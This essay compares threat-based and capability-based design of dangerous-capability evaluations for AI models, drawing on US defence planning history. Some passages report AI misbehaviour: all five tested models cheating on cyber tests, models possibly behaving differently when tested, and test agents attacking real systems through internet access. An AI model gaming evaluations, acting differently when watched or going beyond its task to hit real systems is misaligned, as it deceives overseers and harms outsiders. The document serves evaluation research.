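# Threat-based and capability-based design of dangerous capability evaluations

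## Two ways to start designing a test for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could contribute to severe harm. Most of these tests concern computer attacks, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or AI systems that act on their own. AI developers run them on their own models, usually through a team separate from the one that built the model. Governments and private firms run them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the most capable models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the firm Irregular, describes an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model.

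In threat-based design, test designers specify threats, each with an actor, a harmful outcome and the steps between them, and work backwards to the tests. In capability-based design, they choose a general class of ability, such as finding software flaws or troubleshooting virology experiments, and build tests for it without first specifying who would use it or for what.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on tests for dangerous capabilities when deciding whether to release a model. The results also affect which safeguards a developer adds and how closely it guards the model against theft. Many developers tie these decisions to a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which they must act. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had performed so strongly in early tests that the company could not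 rule out "Critical" cyber capability, a level above the "High" it had given earlier models. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a lax test can let a dangerous model through, while an overly strict one needlessly restricts a useful model and may lead people to distrust the test when a real risk appears.

### Distance to harm

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what route, and what now stops them. A threat scenario is one concrete case drawn from it, with an actor, a target, resources and a sequence of steps. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a talented developer who uses a language model to write advanced ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminals. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

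Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares reaching a harmful outcome to climbing a ladder to a gate. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), the height of each gate stands for how hard an outcome is for a particular actor to reach, not how bad it would be. The ladder is made of the actor's expertise, money, access, staff and tools, and most actors already have part of it. A model can add rungs, but whether the actor then reaches the gate depends on which rungs are still missing. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment, but the actor would still need centrifuges.

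On this account, an impressive skill counts as a dangerous capability only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. Musheno wants evaluators to record the outcome, the actor and what they already have, and the barrier that the model weakens. Evaluators would then record how much the model changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

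### Starting from the hospital

Suppose a criminal group wants to disable a hospital. It has people who can navigate a network once inside, rented ransomware, and a way to collect payment. It lacks an exploit developer, someone who can turn a software flaw into a working method of breaking in.

The nearest published scenarios come from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, who modelled nine kinds of attack. In two of them, attackers at the third of five skill levels break in through an application that faces the public internet and then extort the victim. The class of targets includes healthcare. For each scenario the researchers estimate:

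*expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per successful attack*

Because the attack needs every step, the hardest one matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that the gang gets in on 5% of its attempts and, once in, finishes the job half the time, so 2.5% of attempts succeed. A model that helps the gang get in 20% of the time raises overall success to 10% and quadruples expected harm. A model that instead helps it finish the job 60% of the time increases expected harm by only a fifth. Getting in is the bottleneck, the step that most limits success.

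A threat-based designer would therefore build the test around entry. One task could give people with the gang's skills a few days to write an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in a copy of the remote-access software that hospitals use. Half of them would work with the model and half with whatever tools they already had. The gap between the two groups is the uplift, or how much better a person does with the model than without it. In another task, the model would work as an agent and try to get from the open internet to the patient records on a replica hospital network running ordinary detection software.

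Small changes to the threat change the test. In Gekker and colleagues' worked example, the attacker is a software developer who already works at the power plant or water company under attack, so scouting the target from outside hardly matters. Gekker and colleagues choose to test the ability to move from machine to machine inside the network, and set the threshold at code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. The hospital gang starts outside, so that test would not measure the gang's main difficulty.

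The choice of actor also affects how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to get a model to show its full ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argues that limited elicitation may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated, while a more capable attacker calls for the best methods available. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state's specialists. So if a good evaluator cannot get the model to write the exploit, a low-skilled gang probably can't either, but an intelligence service might.

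A model "passes" one of these tasks by doing it, so a pass is bad news for safety. If the people with the model get in far more often than the people without it, the developer has learned that the model adds risk from groups like this one, and which kind of help to withhold. If they do no better, the developer may conclude that such a gang gains little by this route at this level of elicitation. That is narrower than it sounds. The gang might trick a nurse into giving up a password, or use two models together, a possibility that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists among the limits of testing models one at a time. (The Forum is an industry body of AI developers.)

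Even a careful list of threats has gaps. Murray and colleagues sort attackers into five levels and targets into four classes, but their nine scenarios cover only five of the twenty possible pairs. Some of the other fifteen are far-fetched, since hobbyists can seldom attack a power station. But the researchers also favoured attacks with a long history, and none of their nine targets belongs to the class that contains transport and emergency services, so the set excludes a gang attacking ambulance dispatch, for example. For simplicity, they also measure harm in dollars, which is an awkward way to measure the harm of an attack on a hospital.

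### Starting from the ability

The capability-based designer starts with a capability class, a general ability used in many different tasks. In this example, the class is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the designer does not specify an attacker or a target.

The designer then needs proxy tasks, which Goemans and colleagues define as concrete tasks that evaluators can feasibly run and on which performance correlates with performance on the broader ability. In cybersecurity, these are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to retrieve a hidden string of text and a computer can check the answer. A suite might include spotting the vulnerable function in a large body of code, writing an exploit for a known flaw, and finding an unknown flaw in a program without seeing its source code. The designer would vary the type of flaw, the programming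 language and the difficulty.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of this sort, with 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. Using the same tasks lets AISI compare models from different companies and dates on a single scale. AISI also converts results into human working time. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

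A high score shows that the model has the ability and might help anyone who lacks it, but not whether anyone does lack it, and nobody can convert 71.4% into a number of disabled hospitals. A very low score can be more informative. If a model cannot exploit even simple flaws, it cannot perform that step for the hospital gang or for attackers nobody has thought of. But a speaker in the talk *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* stresses how hard it is to show from a few failed tasks that a model lacks an ability. Neither a high nor a low score accounts for the stolen password, the hospital's defences or the gang's ability to collect a ransom. Murray and colleagues, who relied on existing benchmarks, had none for the steps that involve deceiving people.

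Many real tests mix the two designs. *FUSE* (2026), a framework meant to produce comparable profiles of different models, assumes that defining a dangerous capability requires a threat model, and it fixes one adversary for its measurements. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI designed with threats in mind but without deliberately planting a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model use. For the hospital gang, that looks a lot like the missing exploit developer at a price it could afford. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start,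 as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. The result is strong evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show how the gang would fare with the public version against a hospital that has people watching its network.

### The case for each

The best argument for starting from the threat is that somebody has to make a decision about added risk. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers a model that can, without human help, build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems, but it doesn't specify an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that industry thresholds often leave it unclear whether a novice or an expert is using the model, which can greatly change the outcome. In a threat-based test, evaluators have to specify the user before they start. They can also repeat the test with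 a safeguard on to see how much it reduces the risk. Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds because, without a measure of risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it.

But the usefulness of the uplift figure depends on what the model is compared with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* also warns that many company frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI systems rather than with people working without AI. Each new model can then look like a small advance, even if the series as a whole has advanced a lot.

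Starting from a capability is quicker than starting from a threat. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons between models take days. Tests of a specific bottleneck take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and full simulations of a threat use so many resources that running one for every model may not be feasible. Realistic tests can also be hazardous. The AI Security Institute gave its test agents internet access because real attackers have it, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

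The more fundamental argument for capability-based design is that it does not depend on guessing the threat. Goemans and colleagues, whose own method starts from threats, concede that developers may be unable to foresee new kinds of AI-enabled attack, and that governments keep some existing methods secret. Gekker and colleagues also start from threats, but they recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds, since experts should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed one. Threat-based design assumes that the list of threats is close to complete, while capability-based design assumes that scores on general tasks track real harm.

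Four criteria help in judging how those bets turn out. Coverage is the share of possible routes to harm that a set of tests addresses. A suite that tests only for software flaws, for example, doesn't cover a hospital attack that relies entirely on stolen passwords. Gaming means shaping the test, its assumptions or the behaviour under test to get a desired result. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Models can cheat too, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models did so in AISI cyber tests. Requirement inflation is growth in the number or severity of requirements beyond what the underlying need justifies, as when each reviewer of the hospital test adds another attacker and a better-defended network until the test no longer resembles any real hospital. A blind spot is a route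 to harm that a design leaves out because of how it was built, such as ambulance dispatch in a set of scenarios chosen largely for their history.

Defence planners have faced the same choice for decades: they can prepare for a named enemy in a fixed scenario or build broad capabilities for whatever threats arise. Their record includes theory, wars that tested their assumptions, and audits of what they bought. Governments began testing frontier AI models only in 2023, so AI testing has no comparable record.

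## What planning theory says about fixed scenarios and broad capabilities

Paul Davis, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, published the most developed case for capabilities-based planning in 2002, a year after the US Department of Defense officially adopted the idea. His *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* defines it as planning, under uncertainty, for a wide range of challenges within a budget that forces choices. The definition includes a budget because planners would otherwise end up preparing for anything that might conceivably happen.

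### One enemy to stand in for the rest

For nearly four decades, starting with Robert McNamara's time as defence secretary in the 1960s, American planners relied on a "bounding threat", one so demanding that a force ready for it should be ready for lesser threats too. They described it in one or two "point scenarios", planning cases with every assumption fixed. A typical one from the 1990s specifies the enemies, the number of days of warning, the dates when US forces deploy and fighting starts, and the units on each side.

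Davis calls the method a trick, though one that worked reasonably well for a long time. Defence secretaries knew that their forces would end up fighting wars unlike the scenario. But the Soviet Union was a threat worldwide, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so a force built to face it had to include a broad mix of capabilities.

After the Cold War, the department planned for two simultaneous regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, instead of a war with the Soviet Union. Planners then assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean armies than seemed likely. That looks like requirement inflation, although Davis thinks the United States did need a large force, mainly because its global commitments were so varied. If he is right, the planners used a poor argument to justify a force of sensible size, and that argument gave nobody a reason to ask whether the force contained the right units.

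More fundamentally, the new threats differed in kind from the old one. The Soviet Union had enormous forces, but it was cautious, Washington understood its war plans fairly well, and an attack would probably have come with some warning. The United States also had strong allies. A terrorist group has tiny forces but is a worse threat in nearly every other respect. It gives little warning, its tactics are hard to predict, and it may want to use weapons that kill thousands.

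Even for one war, no single scenario is the hardest in every respect. A huge army is difficult to assemble unnoticed, so the scenario with the largest enemy army tends to come with generous warning. Planners also set their scenarios in places with well-stocked bases, which made the fighting easier than it would be elsewhere. Davis finds it ironic that the department had a reputation for worst-case planning, since its scenarios were harsh on some points and very optimistic on others.

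A bounding case is enough when one threat is at least as demanding as every other threat on every dimension that affects the outcome. If it is harder on some dimensions and easier on others, being ready for it proves little about being ready for the rest. *Portfolio-Analysis Methods for Assessing Capability Options*, a 2008 RAND monograph (Davis, Shaver and Beck), compares three kinds of long-range strike that a president might order. In its illustrative ratings, a strike on a terrorist meeting requires the most speed, since the meeting will not last long. Mobile missiles are the hardest to reach through air defences. Facilities for weapons of mass destruction are the hardest to destroy, and striking them is the most likely to harm people nearby. A bomber that can destroy a buried bunker may still arrive after the meeting has ended. Because each target is the hardest in a different way, none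 of them can serve as the bounding case for the other two.

A force built for a big war may also be hard to split up for a small one, even if the small war is easier in every respect. Davis notes that sending one brigade abroad can virtually incapacitate its division, because the division holds the support units that its brigades share.

### What the argument is against

Davis thinks the common description of capabilities-based planning as the opposite of threat-based planning is a red herring. He says nobody seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise somewhere. He objects to dependence on one bounding threat, represented by one or a very few point scenarios. Planners can study threats extensively without depending on a single one in this way.

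*Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), a US National Research Council review of the Navy's methods, likewise attributes the fault in earlier planning more to point scenarios than to the use of threats. It reports that separate offices in the armed services each analysed a very narrow set of such scenarios, often to argue for a particular ship or aircraft, with assumptions that outsiders could not easily inspect. The offices tended to treat less demanding threats as less important. They also often took their baseline assumptions from a weapon's specifications, which it might never meet, instead of from a best estimate of how it would perform. These practices are all forms of gaming, and a fixed scenario makes them easy because the choice of assumptions largely determines the result.

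Davis concedes that serious planning needs concrete scenarios, and that people think harder and more creatively when the case is real or obviously close to real. The trouble started when planners treated illustrative scenarios as the actual requirement.

One of his own historical successes shows that a broad measure can depend heavily on the study of a specific threat. In 1967 a study of US nuclear forces called Strat-X recommended judging them by how many warheads would arrive at their targets. That number reflected whether the missiles worked, survived an attack and got through defences, and it proved useful in many scenarios. It could leave out accuracy and explosive power only because analysts had looked closely at one particular set of targets and found that almost any warhead under consideration could destroy the vast majority of them. Another analysis of the time showed that a Soviet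 planner would have reached a different conclusion, since very large weapons were an efficient way to attack many American targets.

### From a list of scenarios to a budget

Davis's alternative starts with a long list of named scenarios with almost no detail. His own list has 15, including an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, a war between India and Pakistan, and an American attack on Latin American drug lords. The list is meant to widen the planners' imagination, and he admits it has little other use.

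Planners then ask which missions recur across the list and are hard enough to need senior leaders' attention. Davis calls these operational challenges and suggests seven, including halting an invasion quickly, destroying mobile missile launchers, and intervening in a small war to stop the killing. He states them as missions because more aircraft or communications bandwidth are only inputs, and a commander about to go into battle wants to know whether the operation will succeed. He does not try to list every mission, since some, such as air superiority, will get the Air Force's attention without a reminder from the defence secretary.

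For each mission, planners build a scenario space, the set of all cases they get by varying the uncertain assumptions. Davis sorts these assumptions into six groups: the political and military setting (including warning and allies), each side's aims and strategy, the size of the forces, how well those forces fight, the terrain and weather, and the model's other assumptions. Davis (2005), in the tutorial slides *Introduction to Multiresolution, Multiperspective Modeling (MRMPM) and Exploratory Analysis*, warns that planners still need to build a scenario space even if they use several scenarios. A war in Korea and a war in the Persian Gulf are only two points in that space, and either could come with short or long warning and with many allies or none.

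Planners test each spending option across the space of scenarios and report where it does well, where it does badly and where the result is marginal. They then have to decide how much of the space they can afford to cover, and Davis says no rigorous method exists for this. Multiplying each war's probability by its consequences doesn't work, because the United States' readiness for some wars makes them improbable.

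He suggests a scorecard instead, which he illustrates with invented numbers. A package of small smart bombs and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters both raise the overall score from 5.0 to 6.2, but the bombs cost $50 million and the fighters $600 million. The scores depend on how much weight each goal gets, so he would rescore the options from roughly three different but respectable points of view. An option that ranks high in all of them is a fairly safe choice.

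### Stopping an invasion within 100 kilometres

His main worked example is an armoured invasion that aircraft and missiles must halt before it has advanced 100 km, a distance he chose with the depth of Kuwait in mind. Five quantities drive the result:

- the enemy's speed, 35 or 70 km a day
- the number of armoured vehicles that the defenders must destroy before the army stops, 1,000 or 3,000
- the delay before the defenders can attack, because of enemy air defences, 1 or 5 days
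- the number of vehicles that each "shooter" (an aircraft or its equivalent in missiles) destroys per day, 4 or 8
- the number of shooters in place on the first day, 100 or 200

Two values for each of five quantities give 32 combinations. A simple formula, which ignores reinforcements, captures most of what happens:

*halt distance = speed × (delay + vehicles to destroy ÷ (kills per shooter per day × number of shooters))*

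Suppose the enemy moves at 35 km a day and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles. The defenders have 200 shooters that each destroy 4 vehicles a day. The defenders wait one day for the enemy's air defences to be suppressed and then destroy 800 vehicles a day, so they stop the enemy after another day and a quarter. The enemy covers about 79 km in the full two and a quarter days, and the defence succeeds.

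The table gives the halt distance in kilometres for every combination. The column for 800 kills a day covers two combinations in each row, since 200 shooters with 4 kills each and 100 shooters with 8 kills each both give that total.

| Speed (km/day) | Vehicles to destroy | Delay (days) | 400 kills/day | 800 kills/day | 1,600 kills/day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1,000 | 1 | 123 | 79 | 57 |
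| 35 | 3,000 | 1 | 298 | 166 | 101 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 1 | 245 | 158 | 114 |
| 70 | 3,000 | 1 | 595 | 333 | 201 |
| 35 | 1,000 | 5 | 263 | 219 | 197 |
| 35 | 3,000 | 5 | 438 | 306 | 241 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 5 | 525 | 438 | 394 |
| 70 | 3,000 | 5 | 875 | 613 | 481 |

Only 3 of the 32 combinations meet the goal, all of them in the top row. Davis's fuller model, in which 12 more shooters arrive each day, gives somewhat better results. He counts the first case in the table, at 123 km, as a success. Adding his reinforcements to the simple formula brings that case down to about 106 km and the near miss of 101 km down to about 94. A few cases are therefore close, but most miss the goal by a wide margin. This fits an earlier study of the same problem, *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"* (Davis, Bigelow and McEver, 1999), which found an early halt very difficult but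 feasible in some circumstances.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Hit, Win* describes a halt analysis with a base case in which the enemy's leading forces advance about 70 km a day. At that speed, all 16 combinations in the table fail. A planner who looked only at this case might give up on an early halt, or ask for more aircraft, without learning that slowing the enemy down, for example by bombing the bridges and passes on its route, would make the goal achievable.

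A favourable case misleads in the other direction, by making the defence look safer than it is. Another 15 hours of delay from air defences would use up the whole margin in the 79 km result. With a five-day delay, even the slower enemy advances 175 km before the defenders start firing, and adding shooters cannot reduce that distance.

The choice of case also changes how much each purchase seems to be worth. In the hardest case, doubling the number of shooters shortens the advance by 262 km, but the defence still fails by more than 500 km. In the first case in the table, the same purchase shortens the advance by only 44 km, but that is enough for the defence to succeed. Judging purchases by kilometres saved would therefore make extra aircraft look most valuable in the hardest case, where they could not achieve the aim.

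Analysts often try to deal with uncertainty by taking a baseline and changing one assumption at a time. Davis calls this ordinary sensitivity analysis and contrasts it with exploratory analysis, which tries the assumptions in every combination. In the table's hardest case, the defenders need at least four of the five quantities to change in their favour to reach the goal. An analyst who changed them one at a time would see five failures and conclude that none of the changes helps.

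This example does have a true bounding case. A force that could stop the fast, large army within 100 km despite a five-day delay could also stop all the others. But that army covers 350 km before the shooting starts, so no force of any size in the example can stop it within 100 km. The bounding case is therefore valid but doesn't help planners decide what to buy. Davis and colleagues add that planners who ignore the enemy's possible weaknesses, such as soldiers who give up early, will badly underestimate both what is feasible and what new equipment is worth.

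### Trouble with breadth

The approach proved hard to use. The National Research Council pointed out that capabilities-based planning still had no official definition by 2005. The word "capability" was also a problem because it had several meanings. The 2001 policy document that introduced the idea used it both for what an adversary might be able to do and for what American forces would need to be able to do. Officials also used it for a goal (taking a hill), the tasks that lead to that goal (firing and manoeuvring) and the means (an infantry company).

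In 2004 the department tried to settle what "capability" meant, defining it as "the ability to achieve a desired effect under specified standards and conditions" by using combinations of means and ways to perform a set of tasks. Because this definition includes the goal, the tasks and the means, two offices could each claim to be planning around capabilities and mean different things.

Many military assets serve several missions. A Predator drone can watch a target or attack it, and planners have no obvious way to divide its cost between the two. The more missions they consider, the more often this problem arises, and the less useful a comparison of cost and benefit becomes.

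The most serious objection to planning for broad capabilities is that it multiplies the work. By Davis's own count, eight assumptions with five possible values each give about 390,000 cases. Analysts need more scenarios, more variation within each one and more kinds of solution to compare. The department had put most of its analytical effort into models of two armies wearing each other down, which are not much use for studying insurgents or information warfare. Decision-makers may have to accept less confidence in the results than they would like.

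Davis's answer is to use simple models for the broad search and save the detailed ones for a few places that seem to matter. This worked in *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"* (Davis and Carrillo, 1997), which covered tens of thousands of cases of the invasion problem with a simple spreadsheet model. The National Research Council agreed that large, complex models were unlikely to cover the space. But a simple model can only vary the factors its builders included, so if they left out the factor that decides the war, more runs won't reveal the mistake.

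In their 2008 RAND monograph, Davis, Shaver and Beck offer a compromise they call a spanning set, a short list of test cases chosen so that an option that does well in all of them will very likely do well in whatever situation arises. For long-range strikes, they settled on six cases, with a relatively favourable and an unfavourable version of each of the three targets. Testing six cases takes far less work than testing 390,000, and the set is still much harder to game than a single case. However, choosing the cases requires knowing beforehand which dimensions matter, and they concede that a spanning set is only as good as the thinking behind it.

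### What carries over to AI testing

Davis's main correction applies to AI tests with little change. The hospital test in the previous section, with one gang, one recently disclosed flaw and one replica network, is a point scenario. Evaluators can keep the same threat but vary the gang's skill, the time it has, the kind of flaw and whether anyone is monitoring the network. It is better to vary these together, because the value of a model's help with the break-in depends on what the gang can do once it is inside.

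The rule about bounding cases is also useful, because evaluators already treat their own failure to get an exploit out of a model as a bound on what a low-skilled gang could do. That holds only if the evaluators at least match the gang in everything that matters, including time, number of attempts and access to other tools, so a week of work by experts doesn't bound six months of work by amateurs. Similarly, a model that fails to break into an unwatched network with its safeguards off would presumably also fail if the network were guarded and the safeguards were on. If it succeeds, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the UK's test, whether it would succeed under the harder conditions is still unknown.

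The word "capability" is as ambiguous in AI evaluation as it was in the Pentagon. It can mean a model's ability to write an exploit or a gang's ability to disable a hospital with the model's help. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability concerns the model, while an uplift study measures people using it. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about "cyber capability" only because they measured different things.

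The comparison with defence planning is limited because defence planners build their own forces, while AI evaluators measure a tool that other people might use for harm, or that might cause harm by itself. A success that would reassure a planner is therefore a concern for an evaluator. A force that succeeded in only 3 of 32 situations would be too weak to rely on, but a model that enabled attackers to succeed in 3 of 32 would be a real problem for its developer, because attackers can often choose their situation. To offer reassurance, evaluators have to show that the model fails to help across the whole space of situations, including those they haven't thought of.

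Davis could also leave routine abilities off his list because the armed services would maintain them anyway. No one else covers what an AI evaluation leaves out. The model may still have an ability that evaluators didn't test, and a user may be the first to discover it.

Evaluators also lack a formula as simple as the halt formula. Deeper analysis had shown that Davis's five quantities could stand in for dozens of others, and he could say how they combine. The nearest equivalent for AI, the expected-harm formula of Murray and colleagues, relies on estimates.

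Defence planning resembles choosing safeguards more than it resembles designing the test. A developer choosing between stricter refusals, closer account monitoring and tighter access limits is building its own defences on a limited budget. It could test each option, alone and in combination, against the same varied set of attacks and fund those that work against most of the attacks.

When the concern is that a model will act on its own, evaluators can study the possible attacker in the laboratory and run it as often as their resources allow, which defence planners could never do. But a model may behave differently in a test than it does outside one, whereas an aircraft's range stays the same whether or not an engineer is measuring it.

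## How well planning assumptions matched the wars that came

If Davis is right, a force planned around one or two fixed cases should face wars its planners left out. One rough check is to compare what the US Department of Defense said it was preparing for, in documents published every few years since 1993, with the wars that followed. Over that period, the department switched from planning around named enemies to planning around broad capabilities, then moved back towards named enemies.

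### Two invasions, 1993

In *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993), Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defence secretary, sized American forces to win two regional wars at nearly the same time. In one scenario, a rearmed Iraq invades Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and in the other, North Korea invades South Korea. In both, an army with many tanks attacks an outnumbered neighbour at short notice, and most of the American forces have to come from far away. For each war Aspin allowed four or five Army divisions, ten Air Force fighter wings, 100 heavy bombers and four or five aircraft carrier groups, along with Marines and special forces.

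Aspin did not regard either scenario as a prediction. He wrote that "we most often deter the conflicts that we plan for" and fight the ones we don't expect. His example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States and its allies relied mostly on bases built in the 1980s, when planners worried about a Soviet invasion through Iran.

Neither invasion happened. The Clinton administration instead dealt with crises in Somalia, Haiti, Rwanda, Bosnia and Kosovo (Johnson, 2022, *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part I*). Aspin's review included smaller interventions, but he expected peacekeeping and humanitarian aid to need only small numbers of specialised forces and to have little effect on the overall size of the military. RAND analysts cited in Cohen's *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (2018) found that ordinary peacetime operations could tie up as many resources as a major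 regional war. Peacekeeping was therefore on Aspin's list but had almost no influence on the design, which shows that a list of threats can look complete even when planners have largely neglected one of them.

The plan also depended on moving forces quickly from smaller operations to a big war. In *Bottom-Up Review* (1995), GAO, Congress's audit agency, questioned that assumption and whether the Army would have enough transport and support units.

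The budget also influenced the choice of scenario. According to a 1994 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Clinton and Aspin announced deep spending cuts before anyone had studied their effect on the forces. The force recommended in the first analysis was larger than the budget could pay for, so Aspin proposed winning one war while holding the line in the other. When critics attacked that idea, he went back to winning both. Because the planning case changed twice under pressure from the budget and the critics, it was a weak guide to what the country needed, though Aspin's supporters say he wanted to make the best intellectual case for defence spending.

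### How an enemy might fight, 2001

Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's defence secretary, announced in the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) that planning would move from a "threat-based" to a "capabilities-based" model. The new model concentrates more on how an adversary might fight than on who it is or where the war takes place. Rumsfeld argued that nobody could know which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but planners could anticipate the weapons and methods it might use.

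Officials had largely finished the review before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and published it on September 30. In his foreword, Rumsfeld treats the attacks as confirmation of the new approach, which emphasised surprise, unconventional methods and defence of the homeland. This claim has some merit, since neither of Aspin's invasion scenarios resembled the attacks. But advice to expect surprise would fit almost any unexpected attack, so the match is weak evidence of foresight.

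The department's planning also changed less than the language suggests. The department still wanted to be able to defeat two aggressors in overlapping wars, and it added the option of overthrowing one of them and occupying its territory.

The United States went to war in Afghanistan in 2001 and in Iraq in 2003. Planners had studied a war with Iraq for a decade, so they had the right country. But the United States was the invader this time, and the hardest fighting came after the Iraqi army had lost. Aspin's planners had listed occupying enemy territory as a possible task after a victory and had set aside a division or less of ground troops for that whole phase. Rumsfeld's review also mentioned occupation. According to Cohen, though, the reviews did not mention the second Iraq war or the campaign against insurgents that it required.

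Planning for capabilities did not fill this gap and might have widened it. Cohen thinks the United States would arguably have had even more trouble in both wars if Rumsfeld had fully carried out his plans, which included much smaller land forces.

Johnson, a retired Army colonel and RAND researcher, attributes the mismatch to planners who had no particular enemy in mind and tried to outdo the best technology any future enemy might have. A force able to beat that imaginary opponent seemed certain to beat anyone with worse equipment. This is another bounding threat, based on possible weapons instead of a real country, and it fails for the same reason. Insurgents had far worse equipment, but they were harder to find and they kept fighting.

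### The wars already under way, 2009

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) describes how Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld, turned planning back towards what he called "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries". Planners again relied heavily on scenarios about specific countries. Gates planned to add about 20,000 soldiers to the Army, and the Air Force shifted from fighters towards drones and propeller aircraft suited to smaller wars. The columnist Ralph Peters, a retired Army officer, had argued for this approach by asking whether the owner of a burning hilltop house should put out the fire or buy flood insurance.

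The magazine's editors were uneasy and pointed out that nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as defence secretary in March 1989. Iraq invaded Kuwait the next year, and Cheney fought the war with weapons, including a stealth aircraft, from programmes Harold Brown had started as defence secretary in the late 1970s. On this view, leaders should leave their successors broadly useful forces because they can't foresee which enemies those successors will face.

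The editors also blamed threat-based planning for a series of surprises: the Gulf War, Kosovo, September 11, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban. But Rumsfeld had officially dropped threat-based planning before the last two. Weapons take so long to develop that he was still using forces that earlier planners had designed, so it is hard to blame either method for those two surprises.

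In a 2011 speech that Cohen quotes, Gates said of predictions about the next war, "We have never once gotten it right", and cited Grenada, Panama, Somalia and Iraq among his examples. His policy is easier to defend as a decision to win the wars the country was already fighting than as a bet on what would come next.

Planners also looked beyond current wars. In *Threat-based defence planning*, Borzillo, Dumas and colleagues count 11 scenarios in the 2010 review, including a war with China over Taiwan, Russian pressure on the Baltic states and the collapse of North Korea's government. Planners had considered 45 scenarios in the 1997 review, including peace operations, disaster relief and an attack by an unidentified great power, but still did not anticipate the September 11 attacks. Adding scenarios widens coverage only if the new ones differ from the old in ways that turn out to matter.

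According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, the next review, in 2014, presented Russia and China as potential partners as well as threats and stated that al-Qaeda had become less dangerous in Iraq. Russia's occupation of Crimea and the Islamic State's advance towards Baghdad soon undid those assumptions.

### Back to China and Russia, 2018

The 2018 National Defense Strategy put competition with China and Russia ahead of the fight against violent extremists, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating DOD Strategy* (2019) explains. Elbridge Colby, the defense strategy's principal author, called for a "fundamental shift" in planning, according to the United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy*. The United States would prepare to fight one major power in one region at a time and give less attention to terrorists, Iran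 and North Korea.

A bipartisan commission appointed by Congress broadly agreed with the new priorities. It thought the department had lost its understanding of how to defeat a capable enemy because it had spent 25 years managing crises and fighting insurgents. It warned that the United States might struggle to win, or might lose, a war against China or Russia. Gates had concentrated on the wars at hand because earlier planners had neglected them, and less than a decade later the commission was describing the harm done by that kind of focus.

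Even so, Borzillo and colleagues classify the 2018 strategy as capabilities-based, with a growing focus on specific threats. The official name of a planning method doesn't reliably describe what planners do.

Later events partly supported the strategy. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that Colby's planners had picked a dangerous adversary. The United States did not fight in that war, but it sent weapons and ammunition, and the strain on its supplies added urgency to efforts to expand arms production. Johnson had described the underlying weakness, which is that planners who expect a short war buy small numbers of expensive precision weapons, while a long war of attrition uses up huge quantities of simple ammunition. The strategists had identified the right enemy, but they could not infer from that how long a war would last or what it would consume.

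In 2025, American forces bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and by December the United States had sent 11,000 troops, about eight times the usual number, to the Caribbean in a confrontation with Venezuela. CSIS notes that earlier strategies had mentioned security in the Western Hemisphere only in passing.

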